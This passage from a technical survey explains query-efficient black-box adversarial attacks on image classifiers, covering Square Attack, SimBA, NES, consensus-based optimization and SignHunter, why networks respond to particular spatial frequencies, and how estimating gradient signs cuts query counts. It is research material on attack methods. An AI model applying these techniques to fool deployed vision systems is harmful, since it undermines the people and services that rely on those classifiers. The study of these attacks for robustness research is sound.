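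### Squares and one-pixel stripes

Square Attack's patches are smooth inside, so low frequencies might seem to explain why it needs few queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested its design choices one at a time on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Every version fooled the model on all the images, so failures don't distort the average query counts.

| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
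|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
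| square | one per colour channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| square | one per colour channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering scattered pixels into a square cuts the average from 401 to 153 queries, even when every value has its own random sign. The square is still pixel noise, so low frequencies don't explain this factor of 2.6. Giving each colour channel a single sign makes the square smooth and cuts the average to 73, a further factor of 2.1. A shared sign helps much less when the pixels are scattered. On a log scale, smoothness therefore accounts for a bit less than half of the improvement, and concentrating the change in one place accounts for the rest.

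The one-pixel stripes are harder to explain by low frequency, because they are constant from top to bottom but can change at every pixel from left to right. Their random signs spread energy evenly, on average, over all horizontal frequencies, so three quarters of it lies outside the lowest-quarter block. Yet the attack needed a median of 11 queries when it started from vertical stripes and 20 when it started from random squares, which are much smoother. The median varied by only about one query across repeated runs of the full attack.

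The stripes have only 224 × 3 = 672 free values. By the saving condition, random stripes beat random pixel noise if they hold more than 0.45% of the gradient's energy, and they don't have to vary slowly in both directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to such patterns. Vertical stripes also beat horizontal ones, which contain the same frequencies with the axes swapped, so how fast a pattern varies doesn't fully explain how well it works.

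The starting pattern matters less under ℓ2. With a budget of 5, the average ranged only from 616 to 696 queries across four starting patterns. Smoothness still helped, since giving each value in the ℓ2 updates and starting pattern its own random sign raised the average from 616 to 1,050.

### Different optimizers in the same space

Most of these comparisons use the same algorithm in different search spaces. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026; first posted in 2025) instead compares different algorithms in the same space, NES and consensus-based optimization (CBO). CBO maintains a population of candidate perturbations. At each step, it pulls the candidates towards a weighted average that favours those with low loss, and adds random noise for exploration.

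In one experiment, NES and CBO both searched over low-resolution perturbations enlarged to full size, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 ImageNet images. NES averaged 1,388 queries on Inception v3, 1,044 on ResNet-50 and 729 on VGG-16-BN, while CBO averaged 417, 250 and 140. Failure rates were similar and never above 1.6%. Changing only the optimizer therefore cut queries by a factor of 3 to 5, a larger reduction than NES or SimBA gained from switching to low-frequency perturbations.

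The shape of the perturbations affects the number of queries even when the optimizer stays the same. When Roith and colleagues replaced CBO's usual noise with random squares placed directly on the image, its average on ResNet-50 fell from 250 queries to 96, close to Square Attack's 73. They also reduced the population from 50 candidates to 10, which may explain part of the drop.

CBO's advantage didn't extend to targeted attacks on Inception v3, where it averaged 14,478 queries, compared with 10,164 for NES, and failed more often. A single query count therefore isn't enough to judge how favourable a search space is.

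### Images that the subspace misses

Restricting the search can make some images impossible to attack. In the white-box experiment, success fell to 95.5% with 588 low-frequency dimensions and to 56% with 147, even though the attack had exact gradients. The saving condition can still hold when this happens, because a subspace can hold a large share of the energy on average but very little at a particular image.

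SimBA shows a similar trade-off. In targeted attacks, using low-frequency waves instead of pixels lowered the median from 7,038 to 4,854 queries, but the attack still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries. The pixel version succeeded on all of them. Guo and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency space contains no adversarial example for some images.

That explanation is doubtful for SimBA, because the attack adds higher frequencies as it runs out of low ones. It needs at most two queries per wave, so 60,000 queries cover at least 30,000 waves, nearly 13 times the 2,352 it starts with. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute SimBA's failures in their own tests to its inability to undo bad steps. SimBA uses up an ℓ2 budget of 5 after keeping 625 steps of size 0.2. But the pixel version can't undo steps either, so this doesn't explain why the low-frequency version failed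 more often.

A low success rate may also reflect a poor search. Roith and colleagues ran NES and CBO on ResNet-50 with the same 2,352 low-frequency waves and an ℓ2 budget of 3. NES succeeded on 91.8% of the images and CBO on only 33.7%, so the search space contained adversarial examples for most of the images on which CBO failed.

The best cutoff varies between images. In the boundary attack, Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that higher cutoffs shrank the perturbation quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while lower ones made slower progress but eventually reached small perturbations. They therefore started runs at four cutoffs, from a quarter of the frequencies along each axis down to a thirty-second, and repeatedly dropped the less successful half. The query total includes the queries used by the abandoned runs.

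## Which spatial frequencies image classifiers respond to, and why

On ImageNet, low spatial frequencies seem to hold a disproportionate share of the gradient's energy, but this need not be true of all classifiers. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the images, the architecture and the way networks learn. The last, spectral bias, is easy to misapply because "frequency" in that context does not mean spatial frequency.

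### Two meanings of frequency

Image frequency is how quickly a pattern changes from pixel to pixel, while function frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as the whole image moves through the d-dimensional input space.

How rapidly a classifier's output oscillates as the image changes doesn't determine the spatial frequency of its gradient. For example, a classifier that adds up the pixels with alternating signs, like a checkerboard, has a linear output, which doesn't oscillate. But its gradient is a checkerboard, which has the highest spatial frequency an image can have. If the output is instead sin(1000b), where b is the image's average brightness, it oscillates rapidly as the image gets brighter, but the gradient has a spatial frequency of zero because every pixel has the same derivative.

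A single wave over the input space has the form

f(x) = sin(k·x)

where k is a list of d numbers and can therefore be viewed as an image. The gradient is k · cos(k·x), so it always has the pattern of k. The length of k sets the function frequency, while the image frequency depends on how k varies across its pixels.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn the low-frequency components of a function first. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of one variable. It learned the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. On MNIST, they added label noise that oscillated with the length of the image vector. The network readily fitted noise that oscillated slowly, but fitted fast noise only late in training. *The Convergence Rate of Neural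 Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) predicts that the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency.

Spectral bias concerns the length of k, not its pattern. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way turns a smooth k into noise but keeps its length the same. A fully connected network learns the scrambled images just as well, because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. Spectral bias alone therefore can't explain why gradients would be smooth.

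### From slow functions to smooth gradients

The argument also assumes that images differ from each other mostly along slow waves, and that those differences help to predict the label. Say two classes are 10 units apart along a slow wave and 1 unit apart along a fast one. A function that separates them along the slow wave can change over 10 units, while one that uses the fast wave must change ten times as quickly, so spectral bias favours the slow wave.

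The first premise holds for photographs. *The Shape of Events* (2026) found that the power of ImageNet images falls with spatial frequency f as about 1/f^2.46 over the middle of the range. At that rate, a tenfold increase in frequency reduces the power by a factor of about 290. Whether the second premise holds depends on the task.

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) added label noise that oscillated as images moved along a chosen Fourier pattern, and varied how fine the pattern was. CIFAR-10 networks learned the noise most easily along patterns of low but nonzero spatial frequency. The researchers list several possible causes without choosing among them, including denser training data along those directions, a built-in effect of convolutions, and natural images having little high-frequency content. Under the last explanation, images hardly differ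 along a fine pattern, so the noise hardly varies from image to image and there is little to learn.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) also warns that image frequency and function frequency are different, but reports that features with a high image frequency tend to have a high function frequency too. This correlation was observed in trained models and could be weaker with a different dataset.

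### Measuring the response to each frequency

The most direct test is to add a single Fourier wave to each test image and measure the error rate. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues did this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), giving each wave a fixed ℓ2 length and a random sign. They repeated the test for many waves and showed the error rates by frequency in a Fourier heat map. Ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet made many errors when the added wave had any but the lowest frequencies.

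The ImageNet map shows only the central 63 × 63 of the 224 × 224 frequencies, so it stops at 31 cycles across the image, while the maximum is 112. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped the full range using perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 20/255, and found that their ImageNet networks were most sensitive at low and middle frequencies and fairly robust at high ones. The results are compatible because much of the high end of the first map is in the lower part of the second.

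A well-chosen wave changes far more of a classifier's labels than random noise does. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to every image and tested four ImageNet networks. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, the wave changed 35% to 50% of the labels, depending on the network, while random noise changed 8% to 12%. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit, the best wave for a VGG network changed 72% of the labels and random noise changed 7%.

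But these perturbations are large. The waves in the ImageNet heat map by Yin and colleagues had a norm of 15.7, more than 170 times the median boundary distance measured on a ResNet-50. The loss is unlikely to be linear over such a distance, so we can't infer from a heat map how much of the gradient's energy is at each frequency.

The spectrum of the input gradient shows which spatial frequencies a classifier responds to. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) proved that the Fourier transform of the gradient gives the derivative along each wave. Summing the squares of these derivatives over a set of waves and dividing by |g|² gives the energy share s in the query formula. This describes only the slope at one image, and a large perturbation may reach a region where the slope is different.

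*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses another measure, which records how the network's output changes as one frequency band of an image is gradually replaced with the same band of a second image. The result depends on both the network's sensitivity to that band and how much real images differ in it. An attacker can add far more high-frequency content than photographs contain, so this measure can understate the network's vulnerability to high-frequency perturbations.

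### Why strong attacks can look high-frequency

Random noise and the best attack can rank frequency bands in opposite orders. Suppose a band contains m waves and holds a share s of the gradient's energy. For a linear loss and a perturbation of length ε inside the band,

typical change from random noise = ε|g| · √(s/m)

change from the best attack = ε|g| · √s

Noise therefore measures the average energy per wave, and the best attack measures the band's total.

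The Carlini–Wagner experiment with low-frequency spaces gave a rough estimate that, on a ResNet-50, 2,352 slow waves hold 40% of the gradient's energy and the other 148,176 waves hold 60%. The average slow wave then has 42 times the energy of the average fast one, so slow noise changes the loss about 6.5 times as much as fast noise of the same length. This is why a black-box attacker, who doesn't know the gradient, does better searching the slow waves. The best perturbation still has most of its energy in fast waves, so a white-box attacker confined to them can achieve √0.6, or 77%, of the best possible drop, compared with 63% for one confined to the slow waves.

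High-frequency bands have many waves because the number of waves up to a given frequency grows with the square of that frequency. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) divides the spectrum of 224 × 224 images into octaves, each reaching twice the frequency of the one before. The top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles per image, contains about three quarters of all waves up to 112 cycles.

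Whether perturbations look high-frequency also depends on what they are compared with. Yin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and describe the perturbations' spectrum as uniform, but also as concentrated in high frequencies relative to natural images. Both descriptions are correct, because the power of natural images falls so steeply with frequency that a flat spectrum looks high-frequency by comparison, even though it shows no preference for any frequency.

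Some of the high-frequency content in adversarial perturbations comes from the attack itself. An ℓ∞ attack usually keeps only the signs of the gradient, which turns gradual changes into abrupt ones. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, note that even a gradient restricted to low frequencies gains high-frequency content in this step. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead searches the internal variables of an image generator and produces perturbations concentrated at very low frequencies, while pixel-based attacks give broader spectra. The spectrum of a successful perturbation is therefore weaker evidence of which frequencies a network responds to than the spectrum of the network's gradient.

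### A linear classifier trained on smooth images

Strong low frequencies in the training images can bias a classifier's weights without any help from spectral bias. Take images made of one slow wave and one fast wave, with labels y = +1 or −1. The amounts of the two waves in an image are

slow: 3(y + n₁)

fast: 1(y + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise with mean zero and variance one. Both waves are equally informative about the label, but the slow one is three times as strong.

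A linear classifier's gradient with respect to its input is its weights, one per wave here, so each squared weight is the gradient's energy in that wave. Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.05, goes as follows.

| Updates | Slow-wave weight | Fast-wave weight | Energy in the slow wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.092 | 74% |
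| 7 | 0.144 | 0.155 | 46% |
| limit | 0.111 | 0.333 | 10% |

The first update is proportional to the average of y times each wave's amount, which is 3 for the slow wave and 1 for the fast one, so the classifier starts with a low-frequency bias. With more training, it comes to rely equally on both waves. The fast wave is three times weaker, so it needs three times the weight, which reverses the bias.

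The low-frequency bias lasts if training stops early, if a penalty keeps the weights small, or if the low-frequency wave is sufficiently more informative than the high-frequency one. It also lasts if there is no noise, because then every update points in the same direction. Smooth training images therefore do not guarantee smooth gradients. A network that has learned to use faint high-frequency details may be very sensitive to them because they are faint.

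Extra layers strengthen the early bias. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis analysed a linear network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023). Each frequency's weight is now a product of two factors, and each factor speeds up the growth of the other. In the simplest version, the weight grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the frequency's strength in the data. If the slow wave is three times as strong as the fast wave, its weight grows a thousandfold in the time the fast wave's weight grows tenfold.

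Pinson and colleagues conclude that such networks use only the dominant frequencies of the patterns that distinguish the class averages. These frequencies are low only if the class averages differ mainly in smooth ways. The theory also assumes that images stay close to their class average, the condition under which the toy classifier's bias would last.

### Changing the training images

If the training data cause the frequency profile, changing the data should change the profile. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested this by looking for the shortest label-changing perturbation within small blocks of cosine waves. Every block had the same number of waves, so differences in band size couldn't distort the comparison. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a LeNet on MNIST, the decision boundary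 was close in the low-frequency blocks and far in the high-frequency ones. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even across blocks.

They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances also reversed, with the boundary now closest along high frequencies. The reversal wasn't exact, so the architecture may also play a part. The search used a variant of DeepFool, which can overestimate distances, but that wouldn't explain why the pattern changed with the data.

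Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only the lowest half of the frequencies along each axis. The network became largely insensitive to the missing frequencies and still classified about 90% of the test images correctly. The ordinary network's sensitivity to high frequencies must therefore have come from information in the training images.

Maiya and colleagues found a similar split between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 were concentrated towards high frequencies, and attacks confined to high frequencies were more successful. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, they were concentrated in low and middle frequencies. This fits the SimBA results, in which low-frequency waves saved queries on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

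The difference from CIFAR-10 remained when Maiya and colleagues trained networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. They ran this test because image size could have explained the difference. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so its highest frequency is 16 cycles per image, which would count as low on a 224-pixel photograph. The difference also remained with VGG-16 networks and under ℓ2 attacks.

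They also measured how much the networks depend on low frequencies by randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. In terms of the toy example, ImageNet's slow waves seem to carry information that its fast waves can't replace, so a network trained on ImageNet can keep its low-frequency bias through long training.

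### What convolutions contribute

Convolutions help explain why waves are effective perturbations. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so if the image wraps around at the edges, a wave passing through the layer keeps its frequency, though its strength and position may change. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the directions to which a stack of linear convolutional layers responds most strongly can therefore be single Fourier waves. A fully connected network does not preserve frequency in this way, and in their tests it mostly lacked the sensitive frequencies that convolutional networks had.

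Which spatial frequencies a classifier responds to depends on its filters. Small filters respond similarly to similar frequencies, so the frequencies a classifier is sensitive to tend to be grouped together. Layers that skip positions can also mix frequencies. For example, the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes constant if a layer keeps only every second value, so a network that responds to low frequencies may also respond to some high ones.

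*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that small filters push networks towards high frequencies. A filter that covers just a few pixels can't respond only to a narrow range of frequencies. For example, averaging three neighbouring pixels leaves a constant row unchanged but reduces an alternating row to a third of its amplitude, rather than removing it. Other three-pixel filters can block the alternating row completely, but none can completely block a whole range of frequencies.

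One experiment tested this idea by adding a faint signal for each class to CIFAR-10 training and test images, at low, middle or high frequencies. The networks were linear, with three hidden layers, and scored about 40% on the original images. All of them learned the low-frequency signal almost perfectly. With the high-frequency signal, the network with small filters reached 98%, while the fully connected network and the one with filters as large as the image each reached 41%. A network with small filters that could vary across the image reached only 55%, so the effect depends on using the same small filters everywhere.

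On MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, the attacks' spectra didn't differ between architectures. ImageNet networks with small filters have most of their sensitivity at low and middle frequencies. Small filters therefore seem to make high-frequency signals easier to learn, but the dataset determines whether those signals are useful.

### Vision transformers and newer models

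A vision transformer splits the image into patches and relates them through attention, so it uses few or no convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. The perturbations that fooled the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet. Smaller patches shifted the energy to higher frequencies, and giving each patch its own input weights instead of shared ones shifted it to lower frequencies, as expected from the argument about small shared filters.

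Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered adversarial images and gradually restored the higher frequencies. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40%, because the images became clearer, and then fell to zero as the harmful high frequencies returned. For three transformers, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The experiment shows which frequencies in an unrestricted attack cause errors. It doesn't rule out successful low-frequency attacks on convolutional networks, because the attacks tested could use every frequency.

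Gradient spectra provide similar evidence. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports a high-frequency ratio of 0.55 for a ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. A flat spectrum would score about 0.5. The ratio uses logarithms, which reduce the weight of the largest components, so a few low-frequency components could still hold a large share of the ResNet's gradient energy, and 0.55 shouldn't be read as 55% of that energy being at high frequencies.

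Attention may be part of the reason. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high-frequency components from layer to layer. If so, fine patterns in the image should have less effect on the output, and the gradient should be smoother.

Training still affects which frequencies these models respond to. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changed the order in which different frequencies appear during the training of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. On Fourier heat maps, the new model made fewer errors than the original at low to middle frequencies and more at middle to high ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that adversarial training made the first layer of CLIP, a model that links images and text, favour low frequencies.

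For models that answer questions about images, the evidence so far comes from tests with random noise. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well two InternVL3 models detect faint patterns at each spatial frequency, then added noise of equal strength to images in different frequency bands. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models were best at detecting patterns. The paper calls this noise adversarial, but nobody optimized it against the models, so the results identify promising bands for a blind search but don't show which bands contain the strongest attacks.

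## Estimating gradient signs instead of the full gradient

Under an ℓ∞ budget, if the loss is close to linear, an attacker who knows the sign of every derivative gains nothing from also knowing its size. A sign is one bit, so learning all the signs might take far fewer queries than measuring all the derivatives. This would explain some of the low query counts without assuming that gradients are smooth or share a subspace.

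### How many signs have to be right

For a linear loss, moving the i-th value by ε against the sign of its derivative gᵢ lowers the loss by ε|gᵢ|. The best step does this for every value, so the largest possible drop is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a white-box attack that takes this single step.

A wrong sign raises the loss by as much as the right one would have lowered it. If a randomly chosen fraction p of the signs is right, the expected drop is

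p · ε‖g‖₁ − (1 − p) · ε‖g‖₁ = (2p − 1) · ε‖g‖₁

Getting 60% of the signs right therefore gives a fifth of the maximum drop, and getting 75% right gives half. The ℓ∞ distance r to the boundary is L(x)/‖g‖₁, so the label changes if 2p − 1 is at least r/ε, where p is the fraction of signs that are right. With a budget of ε = 5r, 60% is enough.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images using a single step with ε = 0.05. They set a random 20% of the gradient signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip. About half of the coin flips were right, so about 60% of all signs were right. The network misclassified more than 60% of the images after this step.

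Some of those errors may have had other causes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on Inception v3 and left out the 208 of their 1,000 images that the model misclassified before any attack. Random noise with a similar budget also changes about a tenth of the labels, as in the tests by Tsuzuku and Sato.

In the repeat, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also set the signs of the largest 30% of derivatives correctly, which fooled the network on about 70% of the images. If the derivatives are roughly normally distributed, those 30% account for 58% of ‖g‖₁, so the linear drop was nearly three times as large as with a random 20%. The success rate, however, was only a little higher.

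The attack more likely failed on the remaining images because the loss curves than because some signs were wrong. A single step of full length goes well beyond the region where the original gradient is a good guide. Wrong signs probably weren't the cause. The median ℓ2 boundary distance of 0.27 on Inception v3 corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.00065, again assuming normally distributed derivatives. A budget of 0.05 is 77 times that, so if the loss were linear, getting 50.7% of the signs right would be enough on a typical image.

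### SignHunter on four values

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter attack searches directly over sign vectors. It starts with a guess, flips all the signs, and keeps the flip if the loss improves. It then does the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs.

Take a loss with four inputs and a budget of 0.05:

L(x + δ) = 0.45 + δ₁ − 3δ₂ + 4δ₃ + 2δ₄

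The best signs are (−, +, −, −), which lower the loss by 0.50. Starting from all plus signs, the search goes as follows.

| Flip | Signs tried | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | + + + + | 0.65 | start |
| all values | − − − − | 0.25 | keep |
| first half | + + − − | 0.05 | keep |
| second half | + + + + | 0.65 | undo |
| value 1 | − + − − | −0.05 | keep, label changes |

Confirming every sign would take three more queries, one for each remaining value, for a total of eight. But if L(x) had been 0.35 instead of 0.45, the third query would already have changed the label, even though one of the four signs was still wrong.

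SignHunter moves every value by the full budget in each query, so every query is a possible adversarial image and the attack has no step size to tune. SignHunter also compares losses at the corners of the permitted region rather than slopes at the original image, so it can do better than the true gradient signs when the loss is curved. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, FGSM with the true gradient signs failed on 32% of the images, while SignHunter failed on 21% with up to 10,000 queries.

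### SignHunter's query counts

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared four attacks on Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a cap of 10,000 queries. The average query counts include all images, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, and are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Attack | ℓ∞ failure rate | ℓ∞ average, successes | ℓ∞ average, all images | ℓ2 failure rate | ℓ2 average, successes | ℓ2 average, all images |
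|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 26% | 1,536 | 3,700 | 42% | 1,394 | 5,000 |
| ZO-signSGD | 23% | 1,055 | 3,100 | 52% | 931 | 5,600 |
| Bandits | 7% | 1,010 | 1,600 | 11% | 1,636 | 2,600 |
| SignHunter | 2% | 579 | 800 | 23% | 1,986 | 3,800 |

The published version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020), also reports an average of 12 queries on an MNIST network, where each pixel could change by at most 0.3. According to its abstract, SignHunter fails 3.8 times less often than the best combination of earlier attacks and uses 2.5 times fewer queries.

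Those two ratios are averages over datasets, and the comparison looks unreliable on the smaller datasets. In these tests, Bandits failed on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Yan and colleagues measured a failure rate of 1.2% with a smaller budget. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the competing attacks on an artificial loss function, which may have given them poor settings for real networks.

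The ImageNet result holds up better. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SignHunter on another copy of Inception v3, it had a failure rate of 1.0% and used an average of 471 queries, about half as many as Bandits.

### What it costs to recover every sign

The number of wrong signs in a guess is its Hamming distance from the true sign vector. If each query returned this distance, the attacker would get a whole number from 0 to d, which carries at most log₂(d + 1) bits. Identifying d unknown signs takes d bits, so the attacker would need at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries. For Inception v3, that is about 14,900 queries, one eighteenth of the number needed to measure the gradient one coordinate at a time.

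Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly use this bound to argue for estimating signs. But it is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that any method can work with so few queries, and it is still nearly proportional to d. The bound is also about 26 times SignHunter's average query count, so even if a method reached it, that would not explain the observed counts.

An attacker also can't generally work out the Hamming distance, which is the number of wrong signs in a guess, from the loss. For a linear loss, a query gives the sum of |gᵢ| over the right signs minus the sum over the wrong ones. This determines the number of wrong signs only if all the derivatives have the same known size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to get around this by estimating the typical size from a sample. With 80 derivatives of equal size, an existing search method for Hamming distances recovered all the signs in about 22 queries, but with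 two different sizes it used 51 queries and still got four signs wrong.

The methods that reliably recover every sign need at least as many queries as estimating the full gradient. Flipping one value at a time takes d + 1 queries, the same number as coordinate differences, which also give the size of each component. SignHunter is guaranteed to match FGSM only after about 2d queries.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give an example in which SignHunter needs only three queries. All derivatives have the same size, and the initial guess of their signs is right for the first half and wrong for the second. A random guess would have mistakes scattered over both halves, so flipping a whole half would achieve very little.

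### How far a partial search gets

SignHunter typically succeeds long before it tests single values. Suppose it starts from random signs, the loss is linear and the derivatives are roughly normal. Once it has tested k equal groups, each group has the better of its two settings. A group contains d/k values with random signs, so its contribution to the drop is proportional to √(d/k), and k groups together contribute an amount proportional to √(kd). With every sign right, the drop is proportional to d. The partial search therefore achieves

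share of the maximum drop ≈ √(k/d)

Testing k groups takes about 2k queries, including the earlier passes over larger groups. On Inception v3, 1,000 queries achieve about 4.3% of the maximum drop, with only about 51% of the signs correct. This is more than 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of correct signs, because large derivatives get the right sign more often than small ones. Flipping values one at a time would achieve 0.37% with the same number of queries.

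The label changes once this share reaches r/ε, which again gives the budget-slack formula, k ≈ d · (r/ε)², with both distances measured in ℓ∞. The attack saves queries because it can tolerate almost 49% wrong signs, and it would lose this saving if the budget were small enough.

At the median boundary distance on Inception v3, the formula gives 46 groups, or about 92 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a median of 95 for SignHunter. On ResNet-50, the formula gives about 10 queries but the measured median is 39, so the close match on Inception v3 is probably partly luck.

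SignHunter also does well on networks that are harder to fool. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with at most 5,000 queries per image, fewer than the 6,144 needed to find every gradient sign. Accuracy fell to 47.2%, compared with 45.7% under a white-box attack that used 200 gradient computations per image.

The calculation assumes that the groups have no structure, but SignHunter's groups consist of consecutive values. After 579 queries on Inception v3, it is testing groups of 524 values. If the colours of each pixel are stored side by side, as is usual in TensorFlow, each group covers about 175 neighbouring pixels in a row. The algorithm can start with a guess of all plus signs, in which case the perturbation is made of long horizontal stripes. Such an attack benefits from any similarity between neighbouring derivatives, even though Al-Dujaili and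 O'Reilly describe it as using no prior knowledge about images.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on which values it changes together. Square Attack also moves almost every value by +ε or −ε, but it doesn't try to estimate a gradient. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, SignHunter needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack on average, depending on the ImageNet network. But a version of Square Attack that changed scattered pixels with independent signs needed more than three times SignHunter's average of 129 queries on ResNet-50, even though it also searched over signs.

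### Zeroth-order sign descent

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the NES attack estimates the gradient and then steps against the signs of that estimate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, call this kind of method ZO-signSGD, and *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes NES as a version of it that also projects the image back into the budget.

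After T steps, the expected gradient length is at most of order √d/√T, plus an error that depends on how many random directions each step uses. Sign descent with exact gradients has a rate of 1/√T. At these rates, the zeroth-order version needs d times as many iterations to reach the same accuracy, although Liu and colleagues give the factor as √d.

An attacker needs many queries to reduce the additional error. For a single image and q random directions per step, this error is of order d/√q, so reducing it to the size of the main term takes about dT directions in each of the T steps. Reaching a gradient length of τ then takes on the order of d/τ² steps and d³/τ⁴ queries in total. Ghadimi and Lan's bound for a method that doesn't use signs is of order d/τ⁴ queries, even with noisy function values. The convergence theorem therefore gives no reason to expect signs to save queries, though an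 attack may not need the accuracy the theorem guarantees.

A majority vote over the signs of noisy estimates can also choose the wrong direction. Suppose an estimate of one derivative is 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Its average is −0.1, but nine estimates out of ten are positive, so the vote would usually be wrong. For a linear loss, random directions don't cause this problem, because each one gives the right sign slightly more often than the wrong one.

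Liu and colleagues attacked one image from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ten queries per step. On MNIST, ZO-signSGD took an average of 103 steps to find its first adversarial image, compared with 184 for the same method without signs. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 250 and 302. The perturbations were slightly longer with signs, at 2.38 compared with 2.35 on MNIST and 0.21 compared with 0.18 on CIFAR-10.

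The sample is small, and both methods used the same step-size parameter. The sign-based attack moves each value by this amount, while the other attack first multiplies it by the estimated slope, so some of the difference may come from step length.

### When signs help

Research on training neural networks offers some guidance, although it concerns gradients with respect to weights, not pixels. *signSGD* (2018) measures how evenly a vector v is spread over its entries by its density:

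φ(v) = ‖v‖₁² / (d‖v‖₂²)

The density is 1 if all entries have the same size, 1/d if only one is nonzero, and about 0.64 if they are normally distributed. The paper's comparison favours sign steps when gradients are dense, and ordinary gradient steps when they are much sparser than the curvature and the noise.

Whether signs help also depends on the curvature. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) found that they help on quadratic functions with a few very steep directions that lie roughly along the coordinate axes. Plain gradient descent did far better when the curvature was more even and the steep directions weren't aligned with the axes. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) derives a speedup of up to a factor of d when gradients are dense and curvature is axis-aligned. For an image, each axis is a single pixel value. Convolutional networks process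 neighbouring pixels in much the same way, so a few pixels are unlikely to dominate the curvature.

Signs can also limit the damage from a few very noisy entries, which is part of the motivation for ZO-signSGD. Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026) proved in *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* that this advantage can reach a factor of d if all the noise is in one entry, but disappears from the noise term of their bounds if the noise is spread evenly across entries. The noise from random search directions is nearly even. For a linear loss, a single direction u gives the estimate (g·u)uᵢ for entry i, with variance |g|² + gᵢ². The first term is the same for every entry and is usually much larger than the second.

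### The weaker case for signs under ℓ2

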